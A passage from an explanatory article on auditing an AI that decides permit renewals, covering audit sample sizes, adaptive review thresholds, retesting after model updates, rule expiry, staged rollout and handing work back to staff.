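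The staff who audit the AI also make mistakes, getting 93% of renewals right compared with the AI's 97%. If the mistakes of staff and AI are unrelated, a staff member who rechecks 200 renewals will disagree with the AI about 19 times, and the AI will be right in about 14 of those. The office needs to review each disagreement more carefully, or the audit will underestimate the AI's accuracy.

These formulas also assume that the auditor sets the sample size beforehand. An auditor who keeps checking until the result looks good or bad will get misleading answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides tests that remain valid when auditors choose cases as they go and stop early.

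### Audits that move the boundary

Audit results can also adjust a threshold automatically. In Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues' *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), a person reviews every decision on which the AI's confidence is below a threshold, and spot-checks a random share of the rest. The user chooses α, the share of the AI's mistakes that may escape review. Each time a review finds a mistake, the threshold changes by:

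η × (1 − π − α) ÷ π

Here η is the step size and π is the probability that the decision is reviewed. That probability is 1 below the threshold and equals the spot-check rate above it. Suppose α is 10% and the spot-check rate is 5%. A mistake found in a spot-check raises the threshold by 17η, because reviewers see only about one in 20 of the mistakes above the threshold. A mistake below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η, because reviewers were already catching mistakes there.

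Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of mistakes that escape will approach α even if the cases or the model change. The gap is at most (1/η + 1/spot-check rate) divided by the expected number of AI mistakes. With η at 0.01, the gap could be as large as 12 percentage points after 1,000 mistakes and 1.2 after 10,000. If the permit office handles 6,000 renewals a month, its AI makes 180 mistakes a month and would take more than four years to reach 10,000. These gaps are worst cases, but the researchers acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare.

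They tested the method on screening harmful requests to language models, annotating text, and labeling data. It kept escaped errors under control with fewer reviews than the alternatives. Like Lykouris and Weng, they assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

### Retesting, expiry dates and widening in stages

Retesting after an update takes little work if an office has kept old cases with correct answers. On 1,000 old renewals, a fall from 97% to 93% accuracy would mean about 70 mistakes instead of 30. The office has to score renewals separately, because the rise in the AI's overall accuracy would hide this fall. It also has to keep adding recently audited cases so that the test covers newer kinds of cases, such as those involving cargo bikes.

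*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping the same model version where the provider allows it, and rerunning tests after even minor updates. But *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change a hosted model without telling customers in any form their software can read. It proposes tests for each category of risk, and a review whenever one fails. Yu and colleagues' results are a good reason to retest, but they don't measure how much harm retesting prevents.

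An expiry date protects against changes that nobody thought to test for. The renewal rule might lapse after six months unless a fresh audit supports it. This requires an audit even when nothing has changed, and if someone forgets to extend the rule, the work suddenly returns to staff. The right interval presumably depends on how quickly cases and models change. Tomašev and colleagues consider rigid checks suitable for stable environments. No experiment appears to have tested expiry dates for delegation rules.

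Widening a region in stages limits the damage from a bad rule. The office could first run the AI on renewals without using its answers, then let it decide the renewals with no change of address or vehicle, and later add the rest. Each addition needs its own audit, because the first group is usually the easiest. Bara's untested HAIF framework also expands autonomy in stages.

The test for moving to the next stage can be too easy or too hard. Medicare's "gold card" requires 90% approval, but a provider whose requests deserve approval only 75% of the time would have a 24% chance of earning it on its first ten requests. Passing a test of 300 checks without a mistake would show that an AI's error rate is probably below 1%, but an AI with an error rate of 0.5% would fail that test 78% of the time. Allowing a few mistakes in a larger sample makes a good AI more likely to pass, but delays the savings.

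### Returning cases to people

Suppose the office checks 200 renewals a month and returns all renewals to staff if it finds 11 or more mistakes. If the AI's accuracy had fallen to 93%, a monthly audit would detect the drop 83% of the time. But an AI that was still 97% accurate would fail the audit in 4% of months, which gives a 39% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Requiring a second failed audit of 200 renewals would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the two audits together would detect the drop only 70% of the time.

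The office also needs enough staff to take the work back. Six thousand renewals take 200 hours, more than a full-time employee can do in a month. If the office has cut staff since adopting the rule, it may have to either accept a backlog or keep using an AI that it knows is failing. An audit that identifies the source of the problem can reduce the amount of work staff must take back. For example, if cargo bikes account for most of the new mistakes, the office can return just those 600 renewals to staff, which takes 20 hours.
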